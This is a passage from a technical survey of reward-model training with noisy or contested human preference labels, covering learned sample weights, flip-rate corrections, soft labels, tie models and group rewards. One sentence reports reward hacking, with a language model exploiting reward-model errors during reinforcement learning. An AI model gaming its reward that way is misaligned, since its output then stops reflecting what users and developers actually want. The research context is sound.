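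The procedure starts with every sample weight at 1 and typically divides a full training run into ten segments. After each segment, it calculates how that segment's weights affected the trusted loss, adjusts them, and continues training from the current model. At the end of the run, the model returns to its starting parameters, but the sample weights carry over to the next run. Many of the experiments used ten such runs.

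In the main comparison, each adjustment raised or lowered a weight by 0.1. Over ten runs, the weight of a pair that appears once per run can therefore rise from 1 to at most 2, or fall to 0. These weights are mild compared with the ten-to-one ratios in some fixed schemes.

Driss and colleagues also tried the single-step version, which computes a separate gradient for each update, or 234 per run on 30,000 pairs. It did significantly worse, probably because it misses any benefit of a pair that appears only after further training, such as helping the network learn to recognise a kind of error. They suggest that this difference may explain some earlier negative results for learned weights.

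The longer gradients take a lot of compute. With 77,000 training pairs and a model of only half a billion parameters, the procedure took about 58 GPU-hours to reach a lower loss than every method that uses less compute.

### Results on Arena votes

Driss and colleagues trained on 155,577 votes from Arena, a site where the public compares chatbot responses. They used only single-turn conversations and left out ties. Their trusted set was 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and coding (STEM). Annotators with relevant degrees or software experience had judged some of these pairs, and mathematical correctness determined the labels for the rest. Another 6,796 pairs served as the test set.

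Two experiments on this data gave different figures, so the losses are comparable only within each experiment. A model that always gives both responses a 50% chance has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. The last column converts each loss into the geometric average of the probability that the model gave to the preferred response.

| Experiment | Training | Test loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
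| Guessing | none | 0.693 | 50% |
| Comparison with data selection | best selection method | 0.619 | 54% |
| Comparison with data selection | learned weights | 0.578 | 56% |
| Adapting to STEM | equal weights | 0.663 | 52% |
| Adapting to STEM | learned weights | 0.557 | 57% |

The best selection method was TRAK, which estimates how much each training example affects the trusted loss and keeps the examples with the best scores. It worked best when it kept 90% of the data. When each method kept 10%, TRAK's loss was 1.023, much worse than guessing, and two other selection methods had losses above 1.7. One of them, TracIn, had kept a sample in which the annotator preferred the shorter response in 81% of pairs, compared with 40% in the full data. Driss and colleagues suggest that such a skew teaches the model to use length as a shortcut.

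The learned weights clearly helped, but all these models started close to guessing. The unweighted model had learned very little about STEM from general votes. Loss also depends on the scale of the rewards, so a model that ranks responses well can have a high loss if its margins are too large. Dividing the unweighted model's margins by a constant fitted to the trusted pairs would show how much of the gain comes from scale alone.

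Driss and colleagues tested the effect of noise more directly by adding 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users to between 10,000 and 100,000 ordinary votes. The trusted set was 3,000 Arena votes on sophisticated, specialised prompts. The flagged votes made the unweighted model worse, especially when they made up a large share of the data. Learning weights restored performance in almost every case, and the flagged votes' weights gradually fell during training even though the method had no access to the flags.

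They also mixed human votes with labels that Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave to the same kind of pairs. Its labels matched the human votes 68% of the time, not far below the 73% agreement between InstructGPT's annotators. Without weights, 45,000 human labels worked better alone than with 110,000 Gemini labels added, but with weights the mixture gave the best result of all. A developer can therefore benefit from cheap AI labels without first deciding which ones to trust, as long as the trusted set reflects the preferences that matter.

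### Weighting rules for new data and larger models

A separate weight for each pair is useless for pairs that arrive later. Driss and colleagues therefore also learned a rule that computes the weight from text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The prompt and the two responses each have an embedding of 1,536 numbers. Joined together, they form a vector φ, and the weight is

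w = log(1 + exp(a·φ + b))

where a and b are 4,609 learned numbers in total. The outer function keeps the weight positive. On about 45,000 pairs, this rule performed about as well as separate weights, with roughly a tenth as many numbers to learn.

The weights also worked for larger models. Driss and colleagues learned them with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, froze them, and used them to train models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for one pass through the data. Both kinds of weights improved on equal weighting at every size. The embedding rule still helped when they applied it to all 155,577 votes, most of which had not been used to learn it. This makes learning the rule easier to justify, because a developer can do it with a small model and a subset of the data.

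The transfer experiments are less informative about flipped labels because a rule that only recognised technical prompts would have done well. The training data included 5,000 STEM pairs among 45,000 general ones, and the test was on STEM.

How the rule can handle flipped labels depends on the order of the responses in φ. If the chosen response always comes first, swapping the label changes φ and can change the weight. If the order is unrelated to the label, the weight doesn't depend on the label and can't correct a flip directly. Even in the first case, the rule only adds up separate contributions from the prompt and each response before the final transformation. It can learn to give less weight to labels for a certain style of response, but it has no term for how well a response answers its prompt.

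The outer level can also use other data than trusted pairs, such as a ranking of chatbots. In another experiment, Driss and colleagues chose weights so that ordering chatbots by the average reward of their responses would reproduce their ranking in the original votes. On chatbots held out from training, the rank correlation rose from 0.541 to 0.625. Training the reward model directly on this objective gave only 0.325. However, the ranking comes from the same kind of votes as the training data, so it can't be used to detect a bias that most voters share.

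### Training on the trusted pairs directly

Instead of using trusted pairs to set weights, one can add them to the training data. Driss and colleagues compared the two uses, starting with 33,000 Arena votes and sets of trusted STEM pairs ranging from about 1,700 to 6,796. They used all the STEM pairs for training, all of them for setting weights, or 250 for weights and the rest for training. The split had the lowest test loss at every set size. A few hundred trusted pairs were enough to guide the weights, and the rest were more useful as training examples.

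A theoretical result helps explain why weighting can improve on fine-tuning with the trusted set. Driss and colleagues study a linear regression in which half the labels are correct, the rest have a small systematic error, and the trusted set is too small to learn the task from. If the model is trained on everything and then fine-tuned on the trusted examples, its error does not go to zero, however large the noisy dataset becomes. Training on the subset of noisy data that gives the lowest loss on the trusted set does drive the error to zero, even with only four trusted examples. The proof assumes a perfect search over all subsets of a given size, which no real method can carry out. It also requires enough correct labels to fill the chosen subset, and there would be too few if almost every annotator preferred confident but false answers.

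### Two flip rates for each example

Trusted labels can also serve to estimate how often labels flip. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate two rates for every example and then correct the loss. Their data consists of single responses labelled "good" or "bad", like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that products collect. For an example x, let μ be the chance that a truly good response receives the label "bad", and ν the chance that a truly bad one receives the label "good". With r = 1 for a "good" label and r = 0 for a "bad" one, the estimated true label is

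r̂ = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

This value can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 for a single label, but its average equals the true value if the rates are correct.

A small network, trained to make the noisy examples with their estimated true labels match the trusted examples as closely as possible, predicts μ and ν from the text. Like SelectiveRM, the method uses optimal transport over text and labels together, but it compares the noisy data with trusted labels, where SelectiveRM uses the model's own predictions.

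The reward model then trains with a corrected loss. If ℓ₁ is the loss for the label "good" and ℓ₀ the loss for "bad", the corrected versions are

- for a "good" label: [(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν)
- for a "bad" label: [(1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁] / (1 − μ − ν)

When μ and ν are equal, this is the unbiased correction from rDPO.

Having two flip rates matters when flips favour one kind of response. In the earlier example, flips hit 40% of the labels that should favour a short, correct answer and 5% of those that should favour a long, wrong one, which cut the correct answer's share from 80% to 49%. The formula gives (0.49 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.4 − 0.05) = 0.8, the true share. No single flip rate below one half could recover this share, because the wrong answer would stay ahead after the correction. The developer can learn the two rates from the trusted set.

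### How CleanRM compares with learned weights

Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. They converted the original ratings to binary labels, set aside 5% as trusted, and flipped some of the remaining labels according to another reward model's predictions. The scores are R² on unflipped test labels, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average label.

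| Method | Uses trusted labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM | no | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| MW-Net (Meta-Weight-Net) | yes | 0.062 | 0.423 | 0.716 |
| TrainRef | yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM beat MW-Net, which learns a function that maps an example's loss to its weight, by a wide margin. CleanRM also beat TrainRef, a newer method that uses a small reference set too, by 0.013 to 0.052. SelectiveRM beat MW-Net on every dataset without any trusted labels, so access to trusted labels matters less than how a method uses them. Several other methods had lower mean absolute error than CleanRM.

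In an ablation, the separate flip rates and the way the flips are applied both contributed to the improvement, and the separate rates contributed more. Replacing them with one rate for the whole dataset cut R² on HelpSteer from 0.343 to 0.100. Keeping the separate rates but applying the flips to the model's predictions, as the instance-dependent loss for DPO does, gave 0.232. The three versions ranked in the same order on the other two datasets.

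That result partly reflects how the test was set up. The simulated flip rates varied smoothly with another model's predictions, so a network that takes the text as input had a good chance of learning them. Human annotators' mistakes may not follow such a pattern. Every model also started from a published reward model that already distinguished good responses from bad ones.

Pan and colleagues leave the extension to preference pairs for future work. The two rates would need definitions that don't depend on the order of the responses, such as the rate of flips towards the longer response and the rate of flips towards the shorter one. The corrected loss would also share rDPO's weakness when the model memorises the training pairs.

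### One weight for each dataset

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, learn far fewer weights. They begin by estimating the quality of each example from several predictions by the same model, switching off different parts of the network at random each time. If u is the variance of those predictions and q is the gap between the label and their average, divided by their range, the starting weight is

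w₀ = exp(u − γq)

where γ sets the strength of the penalty for disagreement. The rule resembles Shin and colleagues' combination of low loss and high uncertainty. In a check on 1,000 examples of each kind, hard but unaltered examples had an average u of 0.23 and q of 0.34, while ratings with added random noise had 0.14 and 0.62. With γ = 1, those averages would give weights of 0.90 and 0.62.

The outer level then refines the weights using a validation set and a penalty for moving far from w₀. To avoid differentiating through training, DORM trains two copies of the reward model, one on only the weighted training data and the other on the training and validation data together. If the second copy has a higher loss than the first on some part of the training data, learning the validation labels has made that part harder to fit, so DORM lowers its weight.

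To save computation, Zhang and colleagues assigned one weight to each of five datasets instead of one to each example. HelpSteer2's weight rose from 0.26 to 0.32, while the weight of OffsetBias, a dataset designed to counter common biases in AI judges, fell from 0.16 to 0.06. They interpret a falling weight as a sign of noisy or less reliable data, but it could equally mean that a dataset has little in common with the validation set as a whole.

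The scores below are from RewardBench, for a 12-billion-parameter model with 50,000 training examples and 3,500 validation examples. The methods without an outer level also trained on the validation examples.

| Method | RewardBench average |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.3 |
| Starting weights only | 86.4 |
| Learned weights without starting weights | 89.1 |
| Both | 90.2 |

In DORM, increasing the validation set to 10,000 examples raised the score to 91.5, as much as adding 50,000 training examples did. The main copy of the model also trains on the validation examples, so a larger validation set adds training data as well as better guidance for the weights. The validation examples came from the same five datasets as the training data. The result may therefore not conflict with Driss and colleagues' finding that 250 trusted pairs were enough.

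DORM's advantage seems to have little to do with detecting flipped labels. On a smaller model, DORM beat ordinary training by 2.7 points with no added flips and by 3.6 points when 10,000 of the 50,000 labels were flipped. A single weight for a whole dataset can't separate its flipped labels from its correct ones. All of these models learned to predict ratings by minimising squared error, so the results may not carry over exactly to the Bradley–Terry loss.

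### Rephrased prompts in place of trusted labels

PACMR-DPO needs no trusted labels. Qu and colleagues rely instead on the assumption that rewording a prompt shouldn't change which response is better. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back into English, leaving the responses unchanged. If the current model gives one response at least a 60% chance of being preferred under the original prompt, that prediction becomes the target label for the reworded prompt. The outer level then favours weights that make the model's predictions under the two prompts agree.

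A small network computes the weights from two inputs, the sum and the difference of the two responses' implicit rewards. The method accounts for the weights' effects only one training step ahead, an approach that worked badly for Driss and colleagues. Sharing one network across all pairs may reduce this problem, because errors in individual gradients can average out.

Qu and colleagues flipped labels at random in a summarisation dataset and in HH-RLHF, then had GPT-5.1 compare each model's answers with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO. They also trained the same weighting network on 256 or 512 trusted pairs, and tried a fixed weight equal to the model's probability for the recorded label. The figures are win rates, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties, so the remaining comparisons were not necessarily losses.

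| Guide for the weights | Summaries: 20%, 30%, 40% flipped | Dialogue: 20%, 30%, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased prompts | 61.6, 61.1, 61.1 | 65.1, 74.0, 40.6 |
| Trusted pairs | 52.8, 61.9, 62.6 | 58.9, 73.4, 39.0 |
| Fixed weight | 55.0, 61.5, 49.4 | 62.6, 63.9, 37.5 |

Rephrasing did about as well as the trusted pairs overall. The fixed weight matched it in one setting and came close in two others, so part of the benefit doesn't require an outer level. At the highest flip rate on dialogue, the learned weights barely differed between flipped pairs, which averaged 0.498, and the others, which averaged 0.519. On summaries with 20% flipped, the averages were 0.33 and 0.72, far enough apart to be useful.

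The comparison may understate what a good trusted set can do. Qu and colleagues built theirs by using three language models to judge each pair and reversing a label only if all three judgments contradicted it. They acknowledge that the set, with a few hundred pairs, may also have represented the full data poorly.

Consistency is a weaker requirement than correctness. A model that always prefers the longer response will give the same answer however the prompt is worded, so it satisfies the outer objective. Randomly flipped labels don't create such a bias, so testing with them favours the method. The experiments also used only DPO, and the results might differ for a separate reward model.

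### Weights that reduce reliance on surface cues

A developer who already knows which bias to remove can choose sample weights for that purpose. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) does this to reduce a reward model's preference for long and heavily formatted responses. It uses RM-Bench, a benchmark that contains the same correct and incorrect answers in three styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. The correct answer has the more elaborate style on the Easy split and the incorrect answer has it on the Hard split, so a model that relies on style does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

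They first train a reward model with equal weights. Then they sample many slightly different versions of its parameters, all of which fit the training data about as well, and measure how the loss on each training pair varies together with the benchmark losses. The susceptibility of a benchmark loss φ to a training pair with loss ℓ is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where L is the average training loss. If the versions that do well on a pair also tend to do well on the Hard split, then χ is negative, and more weight on that pair should lower the Hard loss. Wang and colleagues specify the change they want, which is worse performance on Easy and better on Hard. They solve for the weights that would produce it if the effects were linear, and retrain the model from its original starting point.

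The table shows average accuracy over five training runs of a 9-billion-parameter model. The broad target used three losses, one for each difficulty level. The detailed target used fifteen, one for each difficulty level in each of five subject areas.

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Broad target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
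| Detailed target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With equal weights, the model did worse than chance on the Hard split. The broad target narrowed the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard from 45 points to 17, with almost no change in overall accuracy. The model lost about as many correct answers where style had been helping as it gained where style had been misleading. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell under both targets. RewardBench 2 is the more independent check, because RM-Bench supplied both the target for the weights and the main test.

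As a side effect, the broad target sharply reduced accuracy on safety prompts that a model should answer instead of refusing. The weights made this drop easy to investigate. Wang and colleagues traced most of it to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this with an ablation, which led them to the detailed target. The same weights also reduced the bias in models with 2 and 27 billion parameters from the same family, and partly reduced it in a model from another family. This suggests that the weights reflect something about the training pairs, and not only about the model that produced them.

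### Whose judgement the weights pass on

"Trusted" has a clear meaning for mathematics, where someone can check the answer, but a less clear one for the necklace question. Suppose every training label is honest, with 60% favouring the long answer and 40% the short one, while the people who labelled the trusted set choose the short answer 80% of the time. To match their odds of 4 to 1, the outer level would give each label for the short answer six times the weight of a label for the long one. The loss on the trusted set would fall, and the developer might mistakenly conclude that the weighting had removed noise.

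Pan and colleagues motivate their method with an example of this kind, in which one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy and reassurance. They write that both are appropriate and that neither quality always matters more. Yet they treat the practical response as the true preference and count annotators who choose the empathetic one as a source of noise. If the trusted labels came from people who prefer practical help, the method would estimate a high flip rate for everyone who prefers empathy.

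"Trusted" means different things in the other experiments. Driss and colleagues call one of their target sets "Expert" because its prompts are difficult, but the votes come from Arena's ordinary users. Qu and colleagues rely on unanimous agreement among three language models. In Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback test, the trusted labels are AI ratings. All three choices can be reasonable, but they differ in whose judgments determine which labels count.

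A developer should record who labelled the trusted set and what instructions they followed, and should use the set only for questions those instructions settle. If the guidelines put accuracy first and don't mention length, the developer can use trusted labels on factual errors to learn the weights, but pairs that differ only in length should keep a weight of 1. If the score is meant to predict users' choices, the trusted labels on contested pairs should come from a random sample of those users and include every vote.

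### Size, makeup and separation from test data

How many trusted pairs a method needs depends partly on how many numbers it has to learn from them.

| Weights | Numbers to learn | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|
| One per pair (Driss and colleagues) | up to 155,577 | 3,000 or 6,796 |
| From text embeddings (Driss and colleagues) | 4,609 | 6,796 |
| One per dataset (DORM) | 5 | 3,500 to 10,000 |

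Driss and colleagues learned one weight per pair from 3,000 trusted votes, and the weights clearly overfit. The first few adjustments to the weights lowered the loss on test pairs, but later ones lowered it only on the trusted pairs. A developer with a few hundred trusted pairs should start with weights for a handful of groups, such as data sources or the kinds of pairs that the audit found to have high flip rates. An embedding rule is worth trying with several hundred to a few thousand pairs. Any trusted pairs not needed for learning the weights can go into the training data.

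The makeup of the trusted set matters as much as its size. An error that affects 2% of pairs will appear only about five times among 250 random ones, so the developer should include extra pairs of the suspect kind and then scale their losses to restore the intended mix. The set should contain both pairs where the longer response is better and pairs where the shorter one is, so that the weights don't end up favoring longer or shorter responses. It should also include slight preferences and near-ties.

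Qu and colleagues' proof that ideal weights recover the true preferences requires that a pair's chance of entering the trusted set doesn't depend on its label. Trusted pairs can therefore be chosen by topic or length, but not by whether all annotators agreed on them. If only unanimous pairs were trusted, the outer level would train the model towards the exaggerated margins that unanimous votes produce.

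The developer can't test the weights on the same pairs used to set them. Driss and colleagues kept separate sets for learning the weights, deciding when to stop training, and final testing. Their stopping set had only 100 pairs. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.4 across pairs, its average over 100 pairs has a standard error of 0.04, about the size of the gap between learned weights and TRAK. Comparing checkpoints on the same pairs reduces that error, but a few hundred pairs would be safer. The developer should divide the data by prompt before any training, so that no prompt appears in more than one set, and should not look at the test labels until the weighting rule is final.

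## Keeping contested pairs in training

A trusted set can be used to check whether silver tarnishes, but not whether an answer about necklaces should be 350 words or 50. If the reward is meant to represent the language model's users, a split vote between two such answers is information worth keeping. An ordinary reward model mostly loses this information, even when it is trained on every annotator's label.

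### How reward models score contested pairs

Besides sorting the causes of disagreement, Zhang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained one version of each model on only the majority's choice for each pair, and another on every annotator's label as a separate example. On 500 held-out pairs per dataset, they measured how strongly each model favoured the response it scored higher. For Bradley–Terry models, this is a predicted probability, so 0.5 means no preference for either response. For regression models, which predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 ratings, it is the gap between the two predicted ratings.

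| Reward model | Labels | Pairs with an agreed preference | Pairs that most annotators called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, MultiPref | majority | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Bradley–Terry, MultiPref | all | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Bradley–Terry, HelpSteer2 | majority | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Bradley–Terry, HelpSteer2 | all | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Regression, HelpSteer2 | majority | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| Regression, HelpSteer2 | all | 0.68 | 0.34 |

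On contested pairs, the regression model trained on majority labels gave an average gap of 1.22, well above its gap for ties. Where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the gap rose to 1.34, closer to the 1.57 for agreed preferences. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern for the other models, including those trained on all the labels. Training on all the labels made the models less confident about agreed preferences and ties as well as contested pairs.

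They also used AUROC to test whether a small score gap can identify a contested pair. AUROC is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen strongly contested pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the single-score models had AUROCs slightly below 0.5, so their gaps were, if anything, larger on contested pairs. One likely reason is that contested pairs often differ visibly in length or format, and reward models respond to both.

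### A mean and a spread for each response

Zhang and colleagues' alternative gives each response a mean reward μ and a standard deviation s, which represents how much annotators differ about it. The difference between the rewards of A and B then follows a bell curve with

mean μ_A − μ_B and variance s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B

Here ρ is the share of annotators who declared a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. It accounts for people's tendency to judge similar responses similarly, and the model uses it only in training. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A. The same cut-offs apply to B with the signs reversed. Training adjusts the means and spreads to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted share of each label and the annotators' actual shares.

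This lets the model represent a near-tie and a contested pair differently. If the means are equal and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will declare a tie. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, it predicts only 20% ties, and 23% significant preferences on each side.

Zhang and colleagues find contested pairs by subtracting a multiple of the two spreads from the gap between the means and looking for low values. They also train a classifier on HelpSteer2 to predict how many annotators will give each rating from 1 to 5, and they treat a response as divisive if it is likely to receive both 1s and 5s.

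| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, earlier training method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, new training method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classification | needs ratings | needs ratings | 65.9% | 0.648 |

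The best distributional model beat the best single-score model by 0.16 AUROC on each dataset, the paper's headline result. It was no less accurate on MultiPref and about two points less accurate on HelpSteer2. But an AUROC of 0.65 is still low. If 15% of pairs are contested and the divisiveness scores follow bell curves, only about a quarter of the pairs in the highest-scoring fifth would be contested. That is good enough for choosing which pairs to show to more annotators, but not for deleting pairs automatically.

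The spread is also hard to learn from choices alone. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying every mean and every spread by ten leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' fixed cut-offs for ties and slight preferences avoid this problem, but they need ratings of preference strength. Fang and colleagues instead label each response by whether it clears a low quality threshold and whether it clears a high one. If 84% of people would put a response above a low threshold of 0 and 16% above a high threshold of 2, its mean and spread are both 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2.

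With these extra labels, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref ranked 82.9% of RewardBench pairs correctly, compared with 72.6% for a Bradley–Terry model. However, the threshold labels came from a public reward model that scores 93.1% on the same benchmark, so the new model may largely have learned to imitate it. The public model also gives each response one fixed score, so its labels do not directly measure how much people disagree.

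### Soft labels

When several annotators have judged each pair, a developer can train an ordinary reward model on the vote itself. If a share q of them prefer A, the loss with this soft label is

−q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m)

where m is A's reward minus B's. The best margin is again the log-odds of the vote. A declared tie can count as half a vote for each side. Entering each annotator's choice as a separate example gives the same average loss, as long as every pair has the same number of votes. (*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) finds that classifiers trained in these two ways can still settle on different solutions.)

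Fang and colleagues compared soft labels with majority labels. The results given here are for 8-billion-parameter models and include the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. A model that always predicts 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. PPE-P is a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot responses.

| Training data | Labels | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
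|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | majority | 69.0% | 0.244 | 59.9% | 0.275 |
| MultiPref | soft | 72.6% | 0.203 | 60.4% | 0.234 |
| HelpSteer2 | majority | 85.1% | 0.141 | 60.0% | 0.235 |
| HelpSteer2 | soft | 87.1% | 0.130 | 60.4% | 0.248 |

Soft labels did better on seven of the eight measures. But with smaller models trained on MultiPref, majority labels gave higher RewardBench accuracy, by 4 points at 3 billion parameters and 14 at 1 billion. The choice of labels mattered more in reinforcement learning. Fang and colleagues trained a small language model against reward models built from MultiPref and scored its answers with a separate, stronger reward model. Training against the majority-label reward model soon made the answers worse. Fang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, where the language model exploits errors in the reward. They don't report this early decline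 for soft labels.

Work on other kinds of labels also points to a trade-off. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when experts keep disagreeing, their votes are a better training target than any single label. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), however, hard labels gave the best F1, a measure of how accurately a model assigns labels, while soft targets matched the annotators' uncertainty more closely. Matching uncertainty usually matters more for a reward model, because the size of the margin affects how far the language model shifts.

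Soft labels still can't separate a near-tie from an evenly split contested pair, since both have a target margin of zero.

### Ties as a third outcome

If annotators can declare a tie, the model can predict ties as well as choices. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, adapted two classical models to DPO. The Rao–Kupper model assumes that people don't notice a difference smaller than a threshold α:

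P(A wins) = σ(m − α), P(B wins) = σ(−m − α), P(tie) = the rest

In the Davidson model, a parameter ν sets how common ties are:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m) + 2ν e^(−m/2)), P(tie) = 2ν e^(−m/2) × P(A wins)

Davidson's and Rao–Kupper's models both need tie labels. Among the pairs with a winner, Davidson's model gives the same odds as Bradley–Terry, but Rao–Kupper's does not. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) finds that a model without ties misestimates how strong the preferences are.

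Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the two models on translation and summarisation. Task performance fell when they added near-ties to ordinary DPO and marked one response in each pair as the winner. Labelling the same pairs as ties avoided this drop and kept the language model closer to its reference copy. The near-ties were pairs with almost equal automatic quality scores in translation and small DPO margins in summarisation, not pairs that people had declared tied.

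Neither model suits contested pairs well. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes that classical tie models treat a tie as a sign that the two options are nearly equal. However, few people may declare a tie on a contested pair. Chen, Yang and colleagues set the parameters so that equal responses tie half the time. With those settings, a 60/40 vote with no ties gives a best-fitting margin of about 0.8 under both models, about twice the Bradley–Terry value of 0.41, and a predicted tie rate of 45% to 48%. A developer should therefore fit the tie parameter to the data.

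### When a consistent minority looks careless

Other methods estimate how reliable each annotator is. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, describe models that give annotator j a single number a_j, so that

P(annotator j prefers A) = σ(a_j × m)

An annotator with a_j = 0 chooses at random, and one with a large a_j follows the shared reward closely. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes instead that an annotator judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise chooses at random. If a careful annotator would choose A with probability p, this annotator chooses A with probability ηp + (1 − η)/2.

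Like the statistical models used in an audit, both can misjudge people with unusual tastes, because they assume one shared reward. Suppose an annotator judges 100 pairs. On 80 of them, one response is plainly more accurate, and she chooses it every time, like everyone else. The other 20 differ only in length, and she always chooses the short answer while the majority chooses the long one. If the developer treats the majority's choice as correct, she is right on 80% of pairs, so (1 + η)/2 = 0.8 and η is 0.6. She appears to have guessed on 40 pairs, although she never guessed. If the developer gives her labels less weight, her correct judgments about accuracy lose influence too.

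Estimating the reward and annotator reliability together, without treating the majority label as correct, helps only when contested pairs are rare. Suppose 60 annotators always prefer longer answers, 40 always prefer shorter ones, and all 100 agree about accuracy. If 20% of the pairs are about length, then in the best-fitting model all the annotators are careful and the longer answer has a 60% chance of being preferred. If half the pairs are about length, treating the 40 who prefer shorter answers as random guessers fits the data better.

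The pattern of disagreement can reveal the mistake. An annotator who really guessed on 40 pairs would disagree with the majority on about 16 accuracy pairs and 4 length pairs, and would change many of those answers on a second attempt. The consistent annotator's 20 disagreements are all about length, and she would repeat them. Liu, Shi and Sun identify the underlying weakness as using one fixed number to describe a person in every context. Estimating reliability only on pairs that the guidelines settle avoids most of the problem.

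### Separate rewards for groups

A more direct way to represent different tastes is to learn several rewards. For a person in group g,

P(prefers A) = σ(r_g(A) − r_g(B))

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) starts from a model of this kind and tries to infer a new person's reward from a few of their choices.

The groups are hard to find. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) argue that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, that preferences change with the context, and that small groups may supply too little data. Their method needs neither groups nor annotator identities. It trains several reward models and weights them so that the weighted share of models preferring A matches the share of annotators who prefer A. The first model fits the soft labels, each later one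 fits the error that remains, and the method then readjusts the weights.

Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward models on each of four datasets. Two to four of them were enough to match the votes better than any single reward that predicts 100% for one response. On a 60/40 pair, such a reward has a squared error of at least 0.4², or 0.16. That error is easy to beat, because a single Bradley–Terry model with a soft label can also predict 60%. The advantage of having several rewards is that each can be used to train its own language model.

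The rewards may not match real people's preferences, though. Vote shares don't show whether those who prefer short answers also dislike headings, and infinitely many mixtures of opinion would produce the same shares. Only records of who cast each vote could narrow down the possible mixtures.

### Ten annotators, split six to four

Suppose six of ten annotators prefer the long necklace answer to the short one. Suppose also that there are many similar pairs, each judged by ten annotators from a population that splits 60/40, and that the reward model can fit this kind of pair separately. As before, the ideal language model multiplies its original odds of giving the long answer over the short one by e^(m/β), so a weaker penalty β exaggerates the learned preference more. The table assumes the two answers start out equally likely.

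| Treatment | Learned preference, long/short | Long answers at β = 0.5 | Long answers at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79/21 | 94% | over 99.9% |
| All ten labels, with the pair's weight cut to 0.2 | 60/40 | 69% | 98% |
| Soft label of 0.6 | 60/40 | 69% | 98% |
| Two group rewards, one language model each | about 95/5 and 5/95 | 60% | 60% |

Majority voting labels this pair as a win for the long answer. Across similar pairs, a majority of ten random annotators would prefer the long answer 63% of the time and the short one 17% of the time, and the rest would be ties. If the ties are left out, the reward model learns a 79/21 preference for the long answer.

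Down-weighting the pair has the same result as the soft label, because the weight applies equally to both sides of the vote. Both methods teach the reward model the correct split, but neither makes the language model reproduce it. With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), the language model writes the long answer 98% of the time, although four in ten people don't want it. Halpern and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for this amplification of the majority's view.

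The group rewards in the table assume that training stops at a margin of 3 for one group and −3 for the other. The 60% figure holds if the system picks one of the two language models at random for each request, in proportion to group size. The system could also let users choose, or show both answers. Averaging the two rewards into one score would bring back the original problem in a less predictable form. With these margins, the average would be 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6, in favour of long answers. But because each group is unanimous, training can push its margin arbitrarily far from zero, and if the smaller group's margin had reached −6, the average would favour short answers.

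### Discounting the pair and writing a policy

The table's last column is a good argument for discounting contested pairs. If even an accurate 60/40 reward produces long answers 98% of the time, the developer may prefer to keep the preference for length out of the reward and write a rule instead, such as giving a short answer and offering more detail. The developer can also use a rule to require a response that none of the annotators saw. Halpern and colleagues accept that on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population. They add that too many refusals make a system less useful, and that an apparently neutral answer can itself be slanted.

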